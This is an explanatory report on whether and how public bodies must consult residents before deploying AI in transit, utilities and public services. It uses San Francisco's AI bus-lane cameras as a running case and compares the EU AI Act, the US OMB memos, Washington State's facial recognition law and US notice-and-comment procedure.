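# Public Participation Requirements Before Deploying AI in Shared Infrastructure

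## What public participation before deployment means

Public participation before deployment is the practice of asking the people a system will affect for their views before a public body deploys it. Deployment means putting the system into live use, as distinct from designing, buying or testing it. A participation requirement is a law or official policy that obliges the body to ask. Planners have worked under such requirements for roads and housing for decades, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through transit, energy networks and welfare offices raises the question of whether they should also apply to software. The term AI is used loosely, but regulators have begun to define it. According to Utility Dive, New York's utility commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This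 definition covers both a camera that spots parked cars and a model that forecasts power cuts.

### Systems that people cannot easily leave

Shared infrastructure is the transit, roads, streetlights, energy, water and public services that many people depend on and cannot easily opt out of. City buses are one example. Since 2008 the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) has run cameras on its buses to record drivers who block bus lanes and stops. Two parking control officers review the footage by hand and issue about 20 citations a day. In November 2026 the agency's board approved a contract worth up to $55 million with Hayden AI, a local company, for cameras that detect likely violations automatically. Software on the bus saves a short clip of each one, and an officer checks the clip before any citation goes out. The agency expects around 100 citations a day, according to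 Maxwell (2026), in *SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System*. The system affects drivers and pedestrians as well as riders, because they pass in front of the cameras. The agency has promised that the system will blur them, will not use facial recognition, and will delete footage without a violation after 15 days.

Customers may not see the AI that a utility uses. Avista, which supplies electricity and gas in three American states, runs AI on readings from smart meters, the digital meters that log a household's consumption. The software estimates how much of a home's total each appliance used, a technique known as non-intrusive load monitoring. T&D World's *Inside Avista's AI-Driven Customer Revolution* presents this as a way to help with questions about high bills. It may well help, but it also lets Avista's employees see the consumption of individual homes, appliance by appliance.

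Agencies have used algorithms to automate the allocation of government benefits, one of the uses listed in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025). Claimants can apply to only one office, which runs one system for everybody, so a mistake in a rule affects every claimant the rule covers.

AI in shared infrastructure raises a question of consent that an ordinary product does not. Someone who dislikes a phone app can delete it. A household can sometimes refuse a smart meter, but it may be charged for doing so, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) took up a customer's complaint about such opt-out fees in July 2026. A bus passenger cannot opt out of a camera on the bus, and neither can anyone on the street, so people can consent only collectively, if at all. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis in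 urban planning from Montréal, Mushkani (2026) argues that because residents cannot easily opt out of public infrastructure, they need entitlements that do not depend on an agency's goodwill, including the authority to have a system withdrawn.

Most public agencies cannot build AI in-house and buy it from private vendors, as Saxena and colleagues note. Hayden AI's product was already running at 12 other transit agencies or municipalities when San Francisco's board voted, so much of its design was presumably settled before San Franciscans could have been asked about it. In the staff report that opened the purchase, SFMTA (2025) explained that these systems are proprietary, so an agency that comes back for maintenance must negotiate with a sole supplier, which then typically has more leverage. Staff therefore bundled years of support into the original contract. This may well get a better price,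 but it also makes the original contract a bigger decision, and so a more important one to ask people about.

### When the public could be asked

A deployment involves a series of decisions, roughly setting the need, procurement, pilot, launch, expansion and renewal, and an agency could put any of them to the public. The San Francisco cameras are a useful example to follow because they have passed through the early stages and have dates for some of the later ones.

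Setting the need means deciding that a problem exists and that AI is a suitable way to solve it. In San Francisco, staff described the problem as two officers facing thousands of hours of video a year. They considered one alternative, keeping the old equipment, and rejected it. They did not list hiring more officers or painting more red lanes, although they credited red lanes with halving violations on average. At this stage, staff could have asked the public a fairly open question about whether to rely on tickets, red lanes or more officers. Regulators can also ask early. In March 2026 a member of Arizona's utility regulator opened a docket, a formal case file, on AI in energy and water companies, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026). Its title already describes AI as a way to deliver energy and water "More Efficiently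 and Reliably", so even an early inquiry can start by assuming that AI is useful.

Much is decided during procurement, when the agency buys the system. It writes a request for proposals, which tells firms what it wants and how it will score their bids. San Francisco's bidders had to submit performance figures, which the agency would score and then write into the contract as binding requirements. Those requirements set how often the cameras may be wrong, which drivers might have views on. A committee of agency staff, other city departments, other transit agencies and outside experts was responsible for the scoring.

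SFMTA's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that the board authorised the request on 18 November 2025 as one of six items on the consent calendar, a list of matters that the board considers "simple or routine" and passes with a single vote. Any member of the public could have asked for a separate discussion. Four people spoke on the consent calendar, all about other items, though about two dozen had lined up earlier that afternoon to talk about cars on Market Street. Most likely, either few people knew the item was there or they saw nothing in it to object to, but the minutes don't show which.

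The contract itself came back to the board a year later. KQED's *Muni Targets Bus Stop, Transit Lane Double-Parking With Proposed AI Cameras* covered it on the day of the vote, and *SFMTA approves $55 million contract to upgrade Muni transit lane enforcement cameras* (Chinn, 2026) reported the approval. The city's elected Board of Supervisors should consider it in February 2027. The city charter requires the supervisors' approval for any non-construction contract that the city expects to exceed $10 million, so an AI system expected to cost less than that would not need their approval under this rule.

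A pilot is a trial in real conditions. San Francisco plans one on two buses and two routes, after which agency staff will assess performance, quality and safety and decide whether to equip 210 more buses. The plan gives the public no role in that assessment. A pilot seems a natural time to consult the public, since people can see the system working, but agencies use the word for very different arrangements, some of them lasting years. LA Metro's *Bus Lane Enforcement Pilot Program* (2023) records that staff asked the Los Angeles transit agency's board to approve a "pilot" of Hayden AI's cameras on a 63-month contract.

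San Francisco tentatively plans to launch its AI bus-lane cameras with a 60-day warning period and a public education campaign from May 2027, and to issue citations from July. The staff report's section on "Public Engagement and Community Support" is mostly about advertising, signs and leaflets that teach drivers the rules. The section's only evidence of public opinion is a set of surveys in which most riders supported keeping some temporary bus lanes, which is not quite the same as supporting AI cameras to enforce them. Some decisions remain open at launch, including the fines, currently $108 for blocking a lane and $443 for blocking a stop, which the agency has said it will review.

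Expansion takes an approved system to more places or uses. San Francisco's plan includes an option to expand from 212 vehicles to the fleet's other 600 or more buses, subject to the usual city approvals. Renewal comes when the contract runs out. In San Francisco that is after three years, with options for three one-year extensions. By then the agency will have years of records on errors and fines, and residents will know what it is like to live with the cameras. The agency will also have trained staff and a supplier that is hard to replace.

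Early in a project, people can still change almost anything but have little to look at, and by the time they have plenty to look at, the agency has spent the money. Mushkani favors asking early and then asking again, because people tend to experience participation as a token once others have fixed the objectives and the data. The proposed cycle has joint decisions from framing the problem through to maintenance. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) takes the same position, treating participation as authority to decide at set gates, with the possibility of pausing or scrapping a system afterwards. The evidence behind the cycle is modest. It consists of a literature review and four workshops with twenty people, none of whom took part simply as a resident: nine were researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates.

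### Four procedures and Arnstein's ladder

Agencies consult the public mainly through four procedures, including notice-and-comment and public hearings. In notice-and-comment, the agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments for a set period and answers them in its final decision. At a public hearing, anyone may speak to the officials who will make the decision.

In a council vote, elected representatives make the decision. Some American cities have surveillance-technology ordinances, local laws that require public review and a council vote before an agency acquires or uses surveillance technology. Saxena and colleagues counted at least 20 jurisdictions that had passed such laws on police surveillance by 2021. San Diego adopted one after a dispute over cameras in its streetlights.

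A citizens' panel, which scholars call a mini-public, is a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population. It hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Any of the four forms of participation works better if people have something to read, such as an impact assessment, in which the agency sets out a system's purpose, risks and safeguards before deployment.

The standard measure of how much these procedures give the public comes from Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a 1960s federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) defined participation as power and ranked its forms by how much power they transfer.

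| Rung | Group | What residents get |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full charge of a programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of seats, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Shared decisions, by negotiation |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A right to advise |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A hearing for their opinions |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information, usually one-way |
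| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Treatment of their supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | A seat on a rubber-stamp committee |

"A Ladder of Citizen Participation" lists public hearings, attitude surveys and neighbourhood meetings under consultation, its fourth rung. Written comment belongs there too. A duty to answer the comments has some value because it makes the agency give reasons, but the agency still decides. San Francisco's leaflets and signs belong one rung lower, under informing.

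A citizens' panel could fall on several rungs of the participation ladder, depending on how the agency must treat its recommendations. The panel is placation if the agency may ignore them, and ranks higher if the agency has to bargain. In Philadelphia, residents angry at a finished 400-page funding application rewrote the section on their own role. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the city had settled its differences with them.

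Arnstein's ladder has no rung for the council vote, which moves power from one set of officials to another. Federal law gave city councils the final say on Model Cities plans, so Arnstein held that no Model City could count as citizen control. Daniel Patrick Moynihan had argued that councils represent the community. Arnstein countered by quoting Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York ghetto of 450,000 people that had received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years. Likewise, a council vote on bus cameras counts as participation to the extent that the council represents the people the cameras record.

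Arnstein acknowledged several of the ladder's limits. She designed it to be provocative, said the real world might have 150 rungs, and admitted that neither officials nor residents are a single bloc. The ladder also measures only power. A high rung does not guarantee a good decision, and a consultation can change a plan completely if officials listen. Uptake is the extent to which public input changes the decision, and it has to be checked case by case.

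Sherry Arnstein's account of the Model Cities program is a warning to anyone drafting a participation requirement. The federal housing department required that citizens have "clear and direct access to the decision-making process", but many mayors read "access" as permission to keep residents in an advisory role. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities came to share significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it.

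### Reasons for a requirement, and objections

The argument from consent is that people cannot individually refuse an AI system in shared infrastructure, so they should have a chance to refuse it, or set terms for it, together.

Another argument is that residents know things that officials and vendors don't. In one of Arnstein's examples, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions. Saxena and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, citing studies in which community members questioned whether developers had posed the right problem.

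The remaining reason is that people who had a part in a decision may accept it more readily, trusting it more and opposing it less. An agency that doesn't consult the public may face protests and repairs later.

Opponents of a requirement worry first about delay. Consultation takes staff time, facilitators and sometimes payment for those who attend, and the buses stay stuck behind parked cars in the meantime. Saxena and colleagues report that the police surveillance ordinances have slowed the purchase of technology, which some people see as a drawback and others as the purpose.

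They also doubt that the people who take part represent the rest. A 1968 federal staff study of Model Cities found that participants came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the young, and that some attended three to five meetings a week. Organised interests (firms, trade bodies, unions and campaign groups) can participate more easily because they have the staff and money to do so repeatedly. The worry is capture, in which these groups persistently steer public decisions towards their own interests and away from the public's.

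Some argue that technical complexity also limits participation, because few residents can assess a detection error rate and a vendor's code may be closed to them. This problem is older than AI. At a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white asked why the city proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. An official answered at length about costs per square foot and available property. Most of the residents could not follow him, and they endorsed the plan.

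## What the law already requires

Transit agencies and utilities had to consult the public about fares, prices and permits long before they bought AI, but they can usually install an AI system without triggering those duties. Most of the newer rules that name AI require an agency to assess a system before using it, but very few require it to consult anyone outside the agency.

### Fares, rates and permits

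Section 5307 of title 49 of the US Code requires transit agencies that take federal grants for urban service to have a locally designed process for seeking and considering public comment before they raise a fare or make a major cut in service. Agencies do not have to follow the comments.

An AI system triggers this rule only if it leads to a fare increase or a service cut. San Francisco's bus cameras do neither, since the fines they lead to are not fares. If an agency dropped a third of its night buses on the advice of scheduling software, it would have to take comments on the cut, but it would not have to take comments on the software or even mention it. Section 5307 also requires the agency to publish a proposed list of the projects it will fund with the grant and to offer a public hearing on the list. An AI purchase could appear there as one line among many, but an agency that pays for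 the system with local money can leave it off.

In most American states a privately owned utility needs a regulator's approval to change its prices. The regulator opens a formal case, takes evidence and usually lets customers comment. It treats AI as one of the utility's costs and considers whether that cost is reasonable. A customer who dislikes the way Avista estimates appliance use from meter readings would be raising a privacy objection in a case about money, and the objection might well fail. The Kentucky complaint about smart-meter opt-out fees had a stronger basis, presumably because a fee is a price. Regulators can look at AI more widely, as one of Arizona's has done, but they don't have to.

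Environmental law has the most demanding procedure, well beyond most of what AI law requires. Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that binds the EU and most European countries, covers decisions to permit particular activities, such as power stations and large sewage works. The authorities must tell the public concerned early, let it take part while all options are still open, and take due account of the result. But Article 6 applies only to the activities on the treaty's list and to others that may significantly affect the environment, and software rarely does that by itself. Article 6 could cover a data centre. It could also cover an AI system that changed how a sewage works runs, if the change led the authority to revise the works' permit, because the treaty extends the same duties, where appropriate, to updates of operating conditions.

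The people who drafted these laws had transit, utilities and industrial pollution in mind. A camera network or a benefits algorithm can do harm without changing a price, a timetable or a permit. There is still a case for leaving the laws alone, since people already get a say when a decision costs them money or cuts their bus service, and an agency that had to consult on every piece of software would have little time for other work.

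### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 2 of the annex, on critical infrastructure, covers safety components used in running road traffic and critical digital infrastructure and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Another entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits.

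Article 27 is the nearest thing in the Act to a participation requirement. It obliges public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. Banks and insurers must do the same for some uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment has to describe:

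- the process in which the body will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the body will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The body then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the body to consult the people described in the assessment, so an official could complete it without speaking to any of them. In similar cases, the body may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's maker, so a vendor with the same product in a dozen cities could write one assessment for all of them.

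Article 27 does not even require an assessment for infrastructure, because it exempts everything in point 2 of Annex III. AI in a water or traffic system falls under point 2 only if it is a safety component. Otherwise it is not high-risk, unless it falls under another entry. So a city that used AI to control its traffic signals would not have to assess the effect on people's rights, while its benefits office would have to assess a system for checking claims. Cameras like San Francisco's, which look for parked cars and do not recognise faces, don't obviously fit any entry.

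The Act mentions involving outsiders only in its recitals, the preamble paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties, so it does not require agencies to do so. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page states that, where appropriate, those who deploy high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" in the assessment, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

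The final Article 27 omits the duties to consult and to plan for harms that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023. Parliament's amendments, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, would have required all but small and medium-sized deployers to notify "relevant stakeholders" and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected. These groups included equality bodies, consumer agencies, employers' and workers' organisations and data protection agencies, and they would have had six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not produce a detailed plan to mitigate the harms would have had to refrain from using the system.

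Parliament's text would have brought in organisations with the staff to respond within six weeks, rather than residents. Like the final Act, it exempted critical infrastructure, so people who depend on water or road systems lost nothing when the deal dropped the six-week duty. People who claim benefits did lose something, and so did workers. A separate amendment would have required employers to consult staff representatives, with a view to agreement, before using a high-risk system at work, but the final Act only requires employers to inform them.

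An older European law fills a little of the gap. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The regulation lists large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place as an example, so a fleet of camera buses would probably need an assessment. As part of the assessment, the organisation must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, "where appropriate". Officials decide when it is appropriate, and they may weigh it against commercial interests and security. Even with this exception, the duty is stronger than anything in Recital 96, and it does not exempt infrastructure. It does not cover AI that handles no personal data, such as a model that balances pressure in a water main.

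### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed and trimmed the high-risk rules. The duties for Annex III systems, including the Article 27 assessment, now start on 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives their original start date as 2 August 2026. The rules for safety components in products start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament said the delay was needed because the necessary standards and support measures had to be in place first.

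A system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the new rules until its design is significantly changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A benefits office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before having to comply, and an assessment meant to precede deployment would then come long after the system began affecting claimants. The delay also gives agencies a mild reason to buy early.

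The Omnibus also lets a deployer fill in parts of the Article 27 assessment by cross-referring to its data protection assessment. This saves paperwork, and any views that officials gathered from people under the GDPR could carry over, but Article 27 does not require officials to gather any. The EU's AI Office is responsible for writing a template questionnaire for the assessment. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory version of the assessment, found that no template yet existed and used Recital 96 as the basis for involving stakeholders. A question in the official template about whom the agency consulted would probably be the easiest way to make consultation common, but the Act does not require the AI Office to include one.

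The most important change for infrastructure is to the definition of "safety component". The Act already defined it as a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus adds that a part fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A system that serves only non-safety aspects of things like service efficiency, performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the recitals, the European Union explains that the provider, the firm that supplies the system, determines the intended purpose, and that the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified.

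The maker of software that retimes traffic signals to shorten journeys can fairly describe it as an efficiency tool with no safety function. Whether it is a safety component then depends on what a fault could cause. If a fault could show green in two directions at once, the software is a safety component. If a separate controller makes that impossible, it probably is not, even though residents might have strong views on how long the software makes pedestrians wait and which streets it fills with cars.

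People who use infrastructure never had a right to be consulted under the Act, so the narrower definition does not take one away. But when a system is no longer high-risk, the rules on testing, human oversight and registration stop applying to it, which makes the system harder to challenge.

Registration is how the public might find out that a system exists. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database before they start, and the entry includes a summary of the Article 27 findings. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the database as publicly available, though some security-related entries are not. Infrastructure systems, listed in point 2 of Annex III, are again the exception. Under Article 49(5), on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, they go into a national register instead, and the article does not require a country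 to open that register to the public. Security is the likely reason, since a list of the software that runs a country's water supply could help a saboteur. As a result, a resident may be able to look up the benefits office's system but not the water company's.

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in Article 49, which is in the fifth. Read literally, the Act has required registration since August 2026, even though the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and so must register, do not apply until December 2027. It is hard to see how a regulator could enforce the duty before those rules apply.

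### Two White House memos

The nearest American equivalent is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, whose instructions federal agencies must follow. The Biden administration issued the first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, in March 2024 and numbered it M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

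In 2024 OMB split risky AI into two classes. Safety-impacting AI included systems that control the safety-critical functions of dams, electrical grids, traffic control, and water and wastewater systems. Rights-impacting AI included systems that decide who gets critical government services, and the licence-plate readers that law enforcement uses to identify passing vehicles and store their movements. A system could belong to both classes. Agencies had to do an impact assessment for either class, but they had a duty to consult only for rights-impacting AI.

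The 2025 memo has a single class, high-impact AI. OMB presumes that AI belongs to this class if it is used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, traffic control systems, benefit decisions or law enforcement's tracking of private vehicles over time. The public feedback clause covers all high-impact AI, but it is weaker than the earlier version.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
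|---|---|---|
| AI to which the clause applies | Rights-impacting only | All high-impact |
| Core duty | Consult affected communities; seek public feedback where appropriate | Provide an option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Deadline | Before use; 1 December 2024 for systems already running | 3 April 2026 |
| Required subject | Must include the agency's approach to the safeguards, such as opt-outs | None |
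| Methods | Agency must take appropriate steps; six suggestions | Agency is "recommended" to take them; five suggestions |
| If the feedback points to more harm than good | Agency should not use the AI | No instruction in the clause |

If a federal agency wanted AI to control a dam's gates, the 2024 memo would not have required it to consult people downstream unless the system also made decisions about particular individuals. The 2025 memo requires the agency to give them a way to comment, if it judges that appropriate. On paper, the newer memo therefore slightly strengthens participation requirements for dams, grids and traffic control, but it clearly weakens them for licence-plate readers and benefit decisions, where agencies that had to seek out the affected community now only have to provide a way to comment. People can't comment on a system they don't know about, and the 2025 memo also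 dropped the requirements to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and to let them opt out where practicable.

The 2024 duty was less demanding than it sounds, though. OMB's suggested methods included public hearings, but also a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet and a customer survey after a transaction, so an agency could perhaps have met the duty with a comment card. The duty was in force for only about four months before the new memo replaced it, too short a time to learn whether agencies would have taken it seriously. The newer list keeps the hearings and the comment sheet but drops outreach to federal employees' groups and unions.

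Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. The 2025 memo also exempts limited pilots that meet certain conditions.

Neither memo covers most of the infrastructure that Americans use, because both apply only to federal agencies. These include the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that generates electricity. The memos do not cover San Francisco's transit agency, Avista, or the city government of Washington, DC, which the 2025 memo's definition of an agency excludes by name. The 2025 memo also creates no rights for the public, as OMB states in a footnote, so a resident whom a federal agency failed to ask could not use it to demand a hearing.

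### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their compliance for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor, which listed one high-impact use, said it had fully complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished.

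Other agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, which freed those uses from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two uses at a national laboratory, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These changes look defensible, since an office assistant is an odd thing to class as high-impact, but they show that an agency can avoid the feedback clause by revising its own judgement of the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had identified no high-impact uses.

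The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories or replied to FedScoop. The Department of Transportation's missing inventory and lack of reply matter most for shared infrastructure because the department runs air traffic control. Parts of the government had been through long shutdowns, but agencies had had a year's notice, and similar requirements had existed since March 2024.

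Even a complete inventory would give the public little information about participation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to state what steps they have taken to consult end users and the public and to incorporate their feedback. Agencies answer by ticking boxes, and there is no field for what people said or what the agency changed as a result. The question applies only to high-impact systems in full deployment, so the public cannot read the answer until the system is already running. Agencies do have to list systems still in development or procurement, apart from those they may lawfully withhold. A campaigner who checked the lists regularly could learn of a system and write to the agency before it was deployed, with no assurance of a reply.

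### Washington State's meetings

Washington State has gone further for facial recognition. Chapter 43.386 of its state code, in force since 2021, binds state and local agencies. Before using facial recognition, an agency must notify its legislative authority, such as the city council, and then draft an accountability report describing what the system does, what data it uses and how the agency will control it. Before finalising the report, the agency must open it to public comment, hold at least three community consultation meetings and consider the issues people raise. It must then publish the final report at least 90 days before putting the system into use. If it later wants to use the system for a purpose not in the report, it must consult again.

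This is much closer than the federal memos to what Arnstein meant by consultation. People learn of the system while it is still a proposal, and they have three months between the final report and the launch to lobby the council or go to the press. The agency still makes the decision. The council receives the report, but the law does not require it to vote, as some cities' surveillance ordinances do. The law exempts systems that federal rules require an agency to use, and identity checks that an agency runs with a federal agency on travellers at airports and seaports.

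The law's main limit is that it covers only facial recognition. San Francisco's bus cameras could run in Seattle without any meetings under this law, because they do not recognise faces. Legislators can write precise rules for one technology, but those rules leave the next one uncovered. A rule for all AI in public places would avoid that, but it would require meetings about many harmless systems.

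### Canada, the Council of Europe and the United Kingdom

Canada's federal government relies more on publication than on consultation. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Before a system goes live, the department must complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside expert review. Departments earn points for consultation that can help reduce the impact score, but they are not required to consult the public. The directive does not apply to provinces, cities or the utilities they regulate.

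The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 19, each country that joins "shall seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive due consideration, as appropriate, through public discussion and consultation with many kinds of stakeholder. This only obliges countries to try, and it covers AI in general, so a government could meet it with a national debate on AI policy without consulting a town about its cameras. The article's practical use is probably as an argument that campaigners can put to governments that have signed the treaty.

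The United Kingdom has no general statute that makes public bodies consult before they deploy AI. Government policy requires central departments to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools under a transparency standard, which local councils may choose to adopt. British data protection law has kept the duty to seek people's views where appropriate. Courts have set conditions for a fair consultation, including that it take place while the proposal is still at a formative stage, but these apply when a body has chosen or promised to consult or when another law obliges it to. A council that does not consult on its traffic AI will usually be safer in court than one that consults badly, which gives councils a reason not to consult.

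### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Coverage | Form of participation | Force | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transit law, section 5307 | Transit agencies with federal urban grants | Public comment on fare rises and major service cuts | Binding condition of the grant | Anything that changes neither fares nor service, including most AI |
| US utility rate cases | Mostly privately owned utilities | Evidence and comment before a regulator | Binding under state law | AI, except as a cost |
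| Aarhus Convention, Article 6 | Permits for activities with significant environmental effects | Early participation while options are open | Binding on countries that are parties | Software with no significant environmental effect |
| GDPR, Article 35 | High-risk processing of personal data | Views of the people concerned, where appropriate | Binding | AI without personal data; commercial and security interests |
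| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and public services using Annex III systems | None; Recital 96 encourages it | Binding from December 2027 | Critical infrastructure |
| M-24-10 (2024) | US federal agencies, rights-impacting AI | Consultation of affected communities | Binding on agencies until April 2025 | Safety-only AI; waivers |
| M-25-21 (2025) | US federal agencies, high-impact AI | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate | Binding on agencies; no public rights | Waivers; some pilots |
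| Washington State, chapter 43.386 | State and local agencies using facial recognition | Comment period and at least three meetings | Binding | All other AI; some federal and border uses |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments' automated decisions | None required; consultation earns credit | Binding on departments | Provinces, cities and utilities |
| Council of Europe treaty, Article 19 | Important questions about AI | Public discussion, as appropriate | Binding on countries that ratify, as a duty to try | Individual deployments |
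| UK transparency standard | Central government's significant algorithmic tools | None; publication only | Government policy | Local councils, unless they opt in |

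## Notice-and-comment: written consultation on a proposed system

Notice-and-comment could cover much of public-sector AI without any new law. In the United States, the duty to consult comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which covers federal agencies' rules on almost any subject. An agency therefore has to consult on an algorithm if adopting it amounts to making a rule, which agencies usually deny.

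### The American procedure, step by step

Airport body scanners have been through every stage of the procedure, though years late. The scanners detect objects under passengers' clothing, and since 2013 software has examined the scans and marked anything suspicious on a generic outline of a body. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, authorised the scanners in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), a rule whose history shows the stages in order.

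1. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. TSA published its notice on 26 March 2013.
2. The agency takes written comments. The APA sets no minimum period, and agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. TSA allowed 90. Anyone may comment, although organised interests write many of the detailed comments and some comments are fake.
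3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. TSA sorted its comments by topic, from radiation to airports' electricity bills, and replied to each group.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The final rule may differ from the proposal only if it is a "logical outgrowth" of it, meaning that commenters could have seen the change coming. TSA published its final rule on 3 March 2016, and it took effect on 2 May.
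5. People whom the rule harms can ask a court to review it. Judges check that the agency followed the procedure and reasoned sensibly, but they do not decide whether the rule is a good one.

An agency can adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, but its duty to answer comments forces it to put its reasons in writing. A commenter who loses can then challenge those reasons in court.

### The English test for a fair consultation

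English judges have their own standard, which dates from a 1985 case about two schools that Brent council in London wanted to close. As Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56* recounts, the judge quashed the closures because the council had consulted parents unlawfully. The case gave its name to the Gunning principles, which *Regina v Brent London Borough Council ex parte Gunning* sets out. A public body that consults must:

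- do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond
- allow adequate time
- take the responses conscientiously into account when it decides

The Gunning principles call for consultation with an open mind, whereas an American agency consults on a rule it has already drafted and probably means to adopt. But American agencies must answer comments in writing, which the Gunning principles do not require.

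The UK Supreme Court endorsed the principles in a case about council tax. Haringey council in London had to consult on a plan to cut poorer residents' tax relief, but described only the cut it preferred. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the judges unanimously found the consultation unlawful. By that standard, if San Francisco's transit staff had asked the public about AI cameras, they might have had to mention alternatives such as more officers or more red lanes. Although the residents won, the judges did not make Haringey consult again because they thought that would be disproportionate.

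### When adopting an algorithm counts as making a rule

The APA defines a rule broadly, as almost any agency statement that will apply in future and that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. But an agency may skip comment for a rule about its own procedures, for an interpretation of existing law, for a general statement of policy, or when it has "good cause", such as an emergency.

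TSA relied on every exception except good cause. In May 2009, more than 30 organisations asked the government to stop using scanners as the main method of screening until it had held a 90-day public rulemaking. TSA replied to their other concerns but ignored the request for a rulemaking. By the end of 2010 it had 486 scanners at 78 airports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, challenged TSA in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which agreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2011) that TSA should have consulted the public.

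TSA argued that the change was procedural, because passengers had always had to pass through a checkpoint. The judges thought this description too abstract. A scanner that produced an image of an unclothed body intruded on privacy in a way that a metal detector did not, and they considered the effect on the public serious enough to require comment. TSA also argued that it was merely interpreting its legal duty to detect weapons. The judges rejected this too, because any agency with a broad mandate could otherwise write an equally broad regulation and then avoid public comment by presenting new requirements as interpretations of it.

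TSA's remaining argument was that its use of scanners was only a policy, since it could stop using them whenever it wished. The judges focused on passengers, who had to comply with the screening in force on the day of their flight even if TSA might later change it.

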